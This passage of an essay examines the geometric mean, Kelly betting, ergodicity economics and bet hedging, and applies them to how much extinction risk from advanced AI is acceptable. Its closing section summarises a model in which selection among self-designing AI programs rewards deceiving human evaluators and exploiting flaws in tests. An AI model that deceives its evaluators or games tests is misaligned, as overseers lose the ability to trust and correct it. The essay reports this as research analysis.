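By 1971 Samuelson was criticizing the use of the geometric mean itself. In a paper reprinted as *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences of Investing* (2011), he disputed the view of some authorities that, over enough rounds, maximizing it would come close to maximizing anyone's expected utility. Fight Finance, a teaching site, reproduces his example of an investment that turns each dollar into $2.70 or 30 cents with equal probability. The arithmetic mean is 1.50 and the geometric mean is 0.90, so someone who maximizes growth and must invest everything or nothing keeps the cash. An investor with square-root utility takes the risk, because each round multiplies expected utility by about 1.095. This investor has only an 18 per cent chance of ending up with more than the original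 cash after a hundred rounds, and about a one in 750 chance after a thousand. The investor is still risk-averse by any ordinary standard and has made no mistake.

Samuelson accepted the mathematics. In a 1979 paper, reprinted as *Why we should not make mean log of wealth big* (2011), he granted that the growth maximizer will "with odds that go to one as N soars, beat me", but winning that contest was not his goal.

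### The quarrel over ergodicity economics

Peters thinks this treats caution as a matter of taste when it depends on the situation. In his 2011 paper, *The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox*, he accepts that maximizing growth over time is mathematically equivalent to using Bernoulli's logarithmic utility. But Bernoulli was equally willing to accept a square root, which has no such link to growth. Peters objects that people who may choose any utility function can choose one that justifies recklessness, and Bankman-Fried's linear utility function is a fair example. In *Evaluating gambles using dynamics*, written with the physicist Murray Gell-Mann, the way wealth grows determines which quantity to average. It is the change in the logarithm of wealth if gains multiply, and the change in wealth itself if they add up. How cautious to be then depends on a person's wealth and how it grows,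 not on their temperament.

This idea is nearly right for a lineage, because plants have no preferences and the type that grows faster in the long run tends to take over. But people can understand which option grows fastest and still want something else. Lawson (2022), in *Expected Growth Criterion*, asks what axioms a person's preferences must obey for that person to maximize growth over time. This treats growth as a goal that a person might or might not have.

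*Economists' views on the ergodicity problem* (Doctor, Wakker and Wang, 2020) gives the sharpest counterexample. A person has $10,000 and faces three rounds of one of two processes. Process A divides wealth by a thousand every round, which leaves a thousandth of a cent. Process B multiplies wealth by ten with probability 0.9999, and otherwise divides it by 10 raised to the power 200,000. B gives a better than 99.9 per cent chance of ending with $10 million. Nearly everyone would choose B, yet A has the higher average growth rate. Measured in powers of ten, A loses 3 per round, while B loses about 19 on average because its rare disaster is so extreme.

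Peters could answer that growth rates matter only in the long run, and three rounds are far too few. That is true, but then the growth rate cannot be the right guide to every multiplicative gamble. The example is also awkward for economists who assume logarithmic utility, since it requires choosing A as well, though unlike Peters they can switch to a different utility function.

Doctor and colleagues also reject Peters's claim that expected utility theory implicitly assumes ergodicity. The theory applies to one person making one choice, so it involves no process over time that could be ergodic or non-ergodic. They point out that every decision under uncertainty involves averaging over possible outcomes, most of which will never happen, and that this doesn't require parallel universes.

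Toda objects that ergodicity economics makes too few testable predictions to count as science. He describes an investor who lives for three periods, earns an income, and decides how much to spend and how much to put into shares. A good doctoral student could solve that with standard theory, he writes, but he has seen no solution from Peters's side in the twelve years since Peters's 2011 paper on the share problem. This is a fair question about the theory's scope, but "pseudoscience" is too strong as a general verdict, because in some situations the theory makes a definite prediction and standard theory does not.

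Experimenters have tested one of these predictions twice. In *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans* (2021), participants' choices shifted from roughly logarithmic to roughly linear utility when gains added up instead of multiplying. Doctor and colleagues, who examined an early version, objected that only ten of each session's 312 choices counted towards payment and that the experimenters capped the total. They also thought multiplicative gambles were harder to judge, which would make people more cautious for other reasons. A team led by Skjold ran a new version in 2024. The theory predicted a γ of 0 when gains added up and 1 when they multiplied, and the team estimated about 0.1 and about 1, according to Collins in *The psychological and genes’ eye view of ergodicity economics* (2024). Collins has doubts about the design but calls the result strong. He adds that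 the participants seem to have ignored their money outside the laboratory, which itself needs a psychological explanation. So people may well adjust their caution to the way gains accumulate, but the experiments don't show whether they should.

In *The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, Ford and Kay (2023) describe ergodicity economics as traditional growth optimization with "a new metaphysical justification", and argue that no general theory of decisions under uncertainty can leave out psychology. Peters and ten co-authors replied in the same journal. *Reply to “The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty”* (Hulme, Vanhoyweghen and colleagues, 2023) rejects the charge that ergodicity economics works only where no measurable uncertainty remains.

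Toda's formulas help show how two sides could disagree about this. With a yearly standard deviation of 16 per cent, the average growth rate over a century has a standard deviation of only 1.6 percentage points, which keeps shrinking. But small differences in growth compound, so after the same century an investor one standard deviation above the median has about five times the median wealth, and that gap keeps widening. In the long run, a person who cares only about the growth rate faces little risk, while a person who cares about final wealth faces more and more. Ford and Kay (2024), in *Rejoinder on Ergodicity Economics*, maintain that their criticism remains unanswered.

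### The problem of zero

Any chance of extinction reduces the geometric mean to zero, so an option with a one-in-a-million chance of extinction gets the same score as one with a one-in-two chance. Logarithmic utility has the same defect. Ordinary investing mostly avoids this problem.

Harwood faces this problem directly in *Geometric Averaging in Consequentialist Ethics*, where he proposes that consequentialists consider averaging moral value geometrically. He distinguishes this from adopting a logarithmic utility function. Two people can agree on how good every outcome is and still disagree on how to combine those values when they are unsure which outcome will happen.

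To compare gambles that risk extinction, Harwood replaces zero with a tiny amount ε and lets ε shrink. If one gamble has extinction probability p and another q, the ratio of their geometric means contains the factor ε^(p−q), which dominates the ratio as ε approaches zero. The rule therefore always prefers the gamble with the lower risk of extinction, and other outcomes matter only when the risks are equal. This restores the difference between a one-in-a-million risk and a one-in-two risk, but it has a serious drawback. In Harwood's own example, the rule prefers certainly losing 99.9 per cent of the population to accepting a 1 in 10^100,000 chance of extinction, however large the population would otherwise be. This violates von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity condition, since no chance of extinction is small enough to be worth taking.

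The proposal has odd results on a smaller scale too. Suppose a thousand people will die unless someone acts, and the choice is between saving one of them for certain and a 1 per cent chance of saving them all. Each of the thousand would prefer the second option, which raises their chance of survival from 0.1 to 1 per cent. If only these thousand count, geometric averaging ranks the first option higher, because the second might save nobody. If a million bystanders who are in no danger also count, it ranks the second higher. Harwood admits that this dependence on unaffected people looks absurd, but defends some of it, arguing that humanity might reasonably take fewer risks if it learned that it was alone in the universe.

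### Putting a finite value on extinction

The alternative is to treat extinction as extremely bad but not infinitely so. As an illustration, suppose utility is logarithmic in welfare and extinction is exactly as bad as a fall to 1 per cent of present welfare. A gamble that multiplies welfare by k, with probability q of extinction, is worth taking if

(1 − q) ln k + q ln 0.01 > 0

which means that q must be below ln k/(ln k + ln 100). For a doubling, the limit is about 13 per cent. For a tenfold gain it is about 33 per cent. The same calculation with other values for extinction gives these limits:

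| Extinction is as bad as a fall to | Highest acceptable risk for a doubling | Highest acceptable risk for a tenfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of present welfare | 23% | 50% |
| 1% | 13% | 33% |
| 0.1% | 9% | 25% |
| One millionth | 5% | 14% |

All these limits rule out Cowen's 49 per cent risk for a doubling. They also provide a way to decide which all-or-nothing bets are acceptable, which Alexander's essay left open. But the answer depends on the value in the first column, and the mathematics of growth doesn't determine which row to use. This player also becomes more careful after winning, because there is more to lose. If the value of extinction stays fixed at 1 per cent of the original welfare, then after ten successful doublings the highest acceptable risk for another is below 6 per cent.

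In *The A.I. Dilemma: Growth versus Existential Risk*, the economist Charles I. Jones bases the value of survival on evidence of how people trade money against their own risk of death. In his simplest model, advanced AI makes consumption grow by 10 per cent a year but carries a 1 per cent yearly risk of extinction. Society can stop using it at any time, which ends both the growth and the risk. Each further year of use brings a gain proportional to the growth rate g and a loss proportional to the yearly risk δ. Society should therefore stop when a year of life is worth g/δ (here ten) times a year's consumption. Jones starts from a value of about six times a year's consumption.

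With logarithmic utility, the value of a year of life rises from six to ten times consumption only once consumption has grown about 55-fold. More sharply curved functions reach that point much sooner:

| Curvature γ | Years of AI use | Final consumption, as a multiple of today's | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithmic) | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 | 2% |

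Logarithmic utility, which matches Kelly betting, is the reckless function here. A society with this utility accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction if extinction has a finite value, but accepts no chance of it if extinction counts as zero consumption. The result is also very sensitive to the risk, δ. If δ is 2 per cent, society should stop when a year of life is worth five times consumption. A year of life is already worth more than that, so even a society with logarithmic utility never starts.

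When γ is above 1, utility has a ceiling. At a γ of 2 on this calibration, present utility is 6 and infinite consumption would raise it only to 7, so no amount of wealth justifies a one-off risk above one in seven. Jones finds that if AI also cuts ordinary mortality, the acceptable risk rises several-fold, even for sharply curved utility functions, because years of life can then be gained as well as lost. Someone who valued every year equally would accept almost an even chance of death to double their life expectancy.

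The weak point is the starting value of six, which comes from what people will pay to lower their own risk of dying. Someone who thinks the end of humanity is worse than eight billion separate deaths should use a higher figure. Jones's later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), still uses the private value, this time to estimate how much spending on safety it would justify. He compares the risk from AI with Covid-19, when the United States in effect gave up about 4 per cent of a year's output to address a mortality risk of about 0.3 per cent. He concludes that spending at least 1 per cent of output a year on reducing the risk from AI can be worthwhile even if future generations count for nothing.

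## Whether a civilization is like a lineage

Jones's results depend heavily on how much people value survival, and expected utility theory leaves that value up to them. Evolution might offer humanity a firmer standard, since lineages that ignored the geometric mean have presumably tended to die out, but only if humanity's situation is similar to a lineage's.

### A civilization without rivals

The geometric mean matters in natural selection because types compete. *Evolutionary Foundation for Heterogeneity in Risk Aversion* (Heller and Nehama, 2023) describes a large population made up of several types, each with its own heritable way of choosing between gambles. Mutation occasionally adds a new type, and the fastest-growing type eventually takes over the population.

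Nobody knows of a population of civilizations in which the reckless die out and the cautious replace them, and civilizations don't have offspring that inherit their attitude to risk. Selection can explain why plants that leave some of their seeds dormant are common in deserts, but it doesn't establish what would be best for a single plant or a single civilization.

A defender of the analogy doesn't have to assume competition. Okabe and colleagues point out that bet hedging theory since Cohen has argued for the long-term benefit of hedging without relying on it, and a lone lineage still tends to grow or shrink at its geometric mean. But this is Kelly's argument with seeds in place of money, so the desert plants illustrate it without adding a reason to accept it. The same reply applies, that someone has to want long-run growth in the first place.

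Competition between countries or companies doesn't reliably reward hedging. When a run of dry years kills off the wet-year specialist, the hedging plants take over its ground. But if one country built an AI that killed everyone, the cautious countries would die too. Until then, riskier countries might well have been outcompeting them, as risk-prone types can for hundreds of generations where very bad years are rare. This is an inference from the plant models, not a finding about countries. If it is right, competition within a civilization could encourage the gambles that the analogy is supposed to discourage.

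### Who shares the risk

Economists have used the same mathematics to work out which attitudes to risk people should have evolved. Heller and Nehama (2021), in an earlier version of their paper, summarize the standard result that a population grows fastest in the long run if its members have logarithmic utility for correlated risks and linear utility for independent ones.

Suppose that each individual can either have one offspring for certain or take a gamble that yields an average of either 4 or 0.25 offspring, with equal probability. Each individual faces the same odds whether luck is independent or shared, but the population's growth differs. If everyone gambles and their luck is independent, a large population grows by a factor of about 2.125 per generation, the arithmetic mean. If everyone shares the same luck, the growth factor per generation over many generations is √(4 × 0.25) = 1,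 the same as playing safe.

With shared luck, the population does better if only half its members gamble. Its size is then multiplied by 2.5 in good generations and 0.625 in bad ones, for a geometric mean of 1.25. Heller and Nehama prove that some members should gamble whenever the gamble's average payoff exceeds the safe payoff, even if losing would kill everyone who took part. All of them should gamble only if the safe payoff is no higher than the gamble's harmonic mean, which is the reciprocal of the average reciprocal and is about 0.47 here. If one of the gamble's outcomes is zero, its harmonic mean is also zero, so a population with a safe payoff above zero should never have all its members gamble.

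A catastrophe that kills everyone is a correlated risk within humanity, and under the logarithmic rule humanity should refuse a gamble that risks one. But the same catastrophe might be an independent risk across separate civilizations. If a thousand civilizations, too far apart to harm one another, each took ten gambles with a 90 per cent chance of doubling in size and a 10 per cent chance of extinction, about 349 would survive. Each survivor would be 1,024 times its original size, so the total would have grown about 357-fold. The reasoning that makes a second nest nearly worthless to a lineage with thousands of mothers implies that each civilization should accept such gambles.

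This second step is an inference, and nobody knows whether other civilizations exist. It would also persuade only someone who cared about the total and had no special concern for this civilization, which has a 65 per cent chance of not surviving. Harwood's suggestion that humanity should perhaps take fewer risks if it is alone follows the same pattern. Opposite choices are mathematically optimal at the two levels, and the mathematics provides no reason to prefer one level over the other.

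If evolution gave people a special dread of disasters that strike everyone at once, that would help explain why Cowen's game repels them, but it would not show that the dread is wise. The theory also does not predict that everyone should have logarithmic utility. In simulations by Heller and Nehama, a population with relative risk aversion γ spread evenly from 0 to 2 achieved 99.85 per cent of the best possible growth rate. Varied attitudes to risk help such a population because its bolder members can fail without ruining the others.

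### Growth and survival

People who use the geometric mean to argue for protecting civilization usually care more about whether it survives than how fast it grows. The two goals can call for different strategies. Okabe and colleagues tested this with two versions of their simulation. In one, each individual's number of offspring varies randomly around the average for that year. In the other, each individual has zero, one or two offspring, with a 30 per cent chance of having none in both good and bad years. They ran each setting 10,000 times, again with 100 founders, and counted how many populations survived 100 generations.

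In one set of runs, they held the geometric mean at 0.95 and the bad-year growth rate at 0.8, while making good years better but rarer. The share of surviving populations rose as the variance increased, whereas it should have stayed the same if the geometric mean determined survival.

The reason is that these populations were shrinking. At a geometric mean of 0.95, a typical population of 100 falls to about 0.6 of an individual after 100 generations, so only populations with unusually many good years are left, and those years help more when they are very good. Okabe and colleagues also compared two kinds of population with a geometric mean of 0.775. Each year, the steady kind was multiplied by 0.8 or 0.75, with equal probability, and the volatile kind by 1.2 or 0.5. After 20 years, a typical population of 100 of either kind is again down to about 0.6. But about one time in 17, at least 14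 of the 20 years are good. With exactly 14, the steady population has an expected size of 0.8 and the volatile one an expected size of 20. In the simulations, the volatile kind was more likely to survive from about the fifteenth generation, and this could hold even when the steady kind had a slightly higher geometric mean.

The best strategy also depended on the time horizon. Okabe and colleagues treated the figures from the wet-year and dry-year example as actual growth rates, so every type was in decline. For about the first 30 generations, a half-and-half mixture of the two specialists survived better than either one alone. After about 40, the specialist with the higher arithmetic mean did better than the mixture, despite its lower geometric mean. The differences were so small that it took a million runs to confirm them, so the result is more a reason for caution about the principle than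 a reason to specialize.

Small populations cause a related problem. Okabe and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Weissman and others that found the geometric mean alone does not predict when bet hedging is advantageous. When two types' geometric means differed by about 0.01, the type more likely to take over changed at a population size of around a hundred.

Tal and Tran (2020) reach a result more favourable to the Kelly rule in *Adaptive Bet-Hedging Revisited*. In their model, two lineages compete in the same changing environment for a fixed number of generations. Each lineage's score is its probability of finishing larger than its rival without first falling below an extinction threshold. Without the threshold, and with some randomness in the starting sizes, the Kelly strategy is the only symmetric equilibrium. If both lineages use it, neither can improve its chances by switching. This holds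 for any number of generations, which partly answers the objection that the rule makes sense only in an infinitely long run.

The equilibrium also holds when the risk of extinction is low. At higher extinction thresholds it may move away from the Kelly strategy, disappear or split into several, so the result supports that strategy less where extinction is a serious prospect. The score also rewards outgrowing a rival, which a lone civilization doesn't need to do. Tal and Tran cite other work in which selection favours bet hedging that ultimately makes extinction more likely.

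### When standing still is dangerous

The results for shrinking populations matter because some of Alexander's readers think civilization without advanced AI is in a similar position. One argued that refusing a technology altogether is the real 100 per cent bet. Others replied that AI might help prevent other disasters, or that a tiny risk from AI should not weigh much against a substantial risk of nuclear war.

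Bet hedging theory can support taking a large risk in such a case. In another example from Okabe and colleagues, a population can place its offspring in two habitats. The safe one multiplies their numbers by 0.98 every generation. The dangerous one multiplies them by 1.2 in two generations out of three and by 0.7 in the third. A population of 100 that stays in the safe habitat shrinks to about 13 after 100 generations. Placing roughly 85 per cent of offspring in the dangerous habitat and the rest in the safe one gives the highest geometric mean, about 1.0035, and a typical population of 100 then grows to about 142 over the same period.

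The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the fullest case that waiting is dangerous. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. About 170,000 people die every day, and successful superintelligence might cure most of what kills them. In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average without it. With it, they would keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old and live another 1,400 years on average. If launching it now carries a probability x of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when

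(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which means any risk below about 97 per cent. If success added only 20 years, the same calculation would give a limit of 33 per cent.

In Bostrom's later models, people can wait while safety research lowers the risk. The best strategy is often to develop the technology quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment, because researchers learn fastest once they have the actual system to study. Bostrom also warns that a badly designed pause could push development into secret military programmes or become a permanent ban.

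The highest acceptable risks depend on assuming mild risk aversion. Some of Bostrom's models use a γ of 0.26, well below the logarithmic value of 1. He remarks that few people would flip a coin between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. But in the simple comparison above, someone with a γ of 0.26 would accept up to a 40 per cent chance of death for that doubling, and up to 93 per cent for the 1,400 years. With logarithmic utility, and death counted as equivalent to having one year left, the limit for the 1,400 years falls to 49 per cent.

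These calculations cover only people alive today. They will all die, so as a group they resemble a shrinking population, for which a bold gamble can make sense. Humanity as a lineage differs because births replace deaths. If a tenth of people die, the lineage is multiplied by 0.9 and can recover, but a one-in-ten chance that everyone dies gives it a geometric mean of zero. The two cases are equivalent in Bostrom's simple model. A critic on a forum where he posted the paper noted that the model would also justify killing nearly 97 per cent of people for certain so that the rest could live for 1,400 years.

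Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom leaves out future generations, which Bostrom had treated as overwhelmingly important in earlier work. Haggstrom also doubts that most people would accept even a 1 per cent risk of an AI catastrophe for the chance to live to 1,000, though he cites no survey. He thinks developers should at least have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, a subject Bostrom does not discuss. Bostrom acknowledges the first omission in a note at the top of the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, where he says that he put off an analysis aimed at minimizing existential risk and that other important factors would affect the best timing.

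A simple calculation shows how much this choice matters. Suppose that launching superintelligence today carries a 10 per cent risk of extinction, that research cuts that risk by a twentieth each year, and that success would remove most other dangers. Waiting another year is worthwhile as long as research lowers the risk from launching by more than the risk from other causes during that year. The first year of research lowers it by half a percentage point, so a person with a 2.5 per cent yearly chance of dying should want to launch at once. If humanity's yearly risk of extinction from other causes is 0.1 per cent, it should wait about three decades, until the risk from AI is down to about 2 per cent. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* likewise finds that risks of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that people who care mainly about their own survival should accept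 higher risks.

The rule of never accepting any chance of extinction can't be followed, because background risk means that refusing AI carries some chance of it too. But refusing is less final than building, since people who decline to build superintelligence this year can usually build it later, unless some other disaster or a permanent ban prevents them.

### Stakes that can fail separately

Some of Alexander's readers also denied that AI is a single bet. One pointed out that a chess program, a chatbot and an image generator were separate projects, and that a Kelly bettor would raise the stakes if such projects went well and lower them if they went badly. That is a fair use of the rule when people can recover from a system's failures.

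But dividing a project into stages may only spread the probability of ruin across them, with the whole stake still at risk in each one. The small risks then add up, as they do over Alexander's ten technologies. A Kelly bettor who stakes a tenth of the bankroll still has nine tenths after losing. A stage of AI development is a small stake in this sense only if most of civilization would survive its failure.

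The same condition applies to dividing the work between countries. In Heller and Nehama's example, letting half the population gamble helps because the other half keeps its safe payoff whatever happens. Countries that abstain from building AI are a reserve, like dormant seeds, only if they would survive a failure in another country. Okabe and colleagues note that a population survives much better if its members live in different places and experience different histories. If each of 100 founders has a 5 per cent chance of leaving surviving descendants, the chance that at least one line survives is 99.4 per cent when their fates are independent, but only 5 per cent when they all share one fate.

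Stages can still help by providing information. In one of Bostrom's models, developers test a system each time research has cut its risk by another 20 per cent, and the chance of failing a test equals the remaining risk. They can then launch sooner after repeated passes and wait longer after failures. But a system with a 10 per cent risk passes nine times in ten and one with a 20 per cent risk passes eight times in ten, so a single pass hardly distinguishes them. The tests are better at detecting very dangerous systems than at ruling out a moderate risk.

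Bostrom treats the launch as a single event for simplicity, but he allows that it may be a series of gradual steps. Gradual steps would lower the stakes if weaker systems failed in the same ways as stronger ones, and if people could still shut down a strong system after it failed. Whether they could is a question about AI, and we can't answer it using the Kelly criterion or the biology of desert plants.

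### Lineages of AI systems

The biological mathematics applies almost literally to AI in one setting. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, models programs that design their own successors. Each program has a certain probability of producing each possible successor, and those successors design others, forming an endlessly branching tree. Humans do not control the designs, but they decide how much computing power to give each program's descendants, and this amount is the program's fitness.

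Harris calls a program's long-run success its lineage exponent, which is the geometric mean, over many generations, of the ordinary average fitness of the program's descendants in each generation. A lineage whose average fitness alternates between 1 and 4, like one of Stearns's types, therefore eventually loses to one whose average stays at 2.2. A program with low fitness can also win if it designs better successors.

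Average fitness in Harris's model varies because the designs change, not because good and bad years come at random as in Cohen's desert. Fitness can fall indefinitely unless programs preserve what already works. Harris shows that if every program has at least some fixed chance of producing a permanent copy of itself, and fitness has an upper limit, the population's fitness approaches the highest value it can reach. The copies are a reserve against bad designs, somewhat as dormant seeds are a reserve against bad weather.

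This theory describes selection among AI systems and does not establish which gambles humanity should accept. The competing lineages are programs, and humans are part of the environment that selects them. What is good for a lineage may be bad for people. In Harris's model, if programs gain computing power both by being useful and by deceiving their human evaluators, and the two contributions add up, selection maximizes both. Allocating computing power by objective tests instead of human judgement could remove the reward for deceiving evaluators, though programs might still learn to exploit flaws in the tests. The model leaves out communication and strategic behaviour among AIs, as well as their responses to human actions.
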